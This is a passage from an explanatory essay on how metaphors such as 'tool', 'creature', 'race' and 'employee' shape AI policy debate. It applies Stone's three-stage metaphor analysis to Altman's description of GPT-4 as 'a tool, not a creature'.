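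People may also give an opinion about licensing when a researcher asks but never think of it when they vote. Legislators have to consider their party, the companies in their state, and events such as the attack on Hugging Face. Epstein and colleagues don't think public opinion about accountability should directly determine policy, but they say policymakers can use it to predict how people will react to a new rule.

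A comparison can affect a law much more directly if it convinces the few people who write the law. When Christina Montgomery called AI a tool and asked senators to regulate its uses, she needed to persuade only the senators, not the public. The official comment that treats an ordering program as "a tool" of its user can matter to a judge even though few voters have heard of it.

Making Science Public reports that researchers who studied the European Union's AI Act found mostly bland metaphors in it, such as "journey", "war" and "tool". But finding a metaphor in a law doesn't show that the metaphor shaped the rules. The drafters may have agreed on what to require and then chosen a familiar word to explain it.

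### Taking one sentence apart

A reader can examine a comparison without knowing how many people it persuaded. Stone complains that researchers who study political metaphors often invent new categories for each study, which makes their results hard to compare. To give them a shared vocabulary, he sorted 685 metaphors from the MetaNet database into common themes, checked these against 82 earlier studies, and arrived at 49 "narrative frames". He also wants readers to notice which frames are missing from a debate.

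The approach builds on the work of George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued in 1980 that people reason about abstract subjects in terms of more concrete ones. They used the term "entailments" for the further ideas that a metaphor implies. If an argument is a war, for example, one can attack a position, shoot down a point and win. Talk of an AI "race" emphasizes speed and draws attention away from safety, because racers aren't rewarded for stopping to make safety checks.

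Stone describes three stages in the older methods that he wants to make more consistent: identifying the metaphor, interpreting it, and explaining why the speaker used it. Applied to Altman's description of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", they go as follows:

1. **Identify.** The target is GPT-4, and the sentence contains two sources. Altman accepts the tool and rejects the creature.
2. **Interpret.** A tool entails an owner, a purpose and a hand that holds it. Making Science Public (2025) notes that early metaphors of this kind suggested control, because people can pick tools up and put them down. A creature entails appetites, fear and perhaps escape. The sentence highlights the difference between having a will and not having one. It hides the question of how much the software does between a request and a result.
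3. **Explain.** Altman was selling GPT-4 and speaking to senators who could regulate it, but he also thought that people were too inclined to see a person in the machine. Commercial interest and sincere belief could both have produced the sentence, and the wording doesn't tell us which did.

The second stage shows why the sentence sounds so convincing. It gives only two choices, tool or creature, and almost nobody in the room thought GPT-4 was alive, which left "tool". But the fact that software isn't a creature doesn't mean it is like a hammer.

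The most useful missing comparison is to an employee, which Altman made in 2025 when he predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. If senators had heard GPT-4 compared to a new employee, they might have asked the usual questions about one, such as what it may do without permission and who checks its work.
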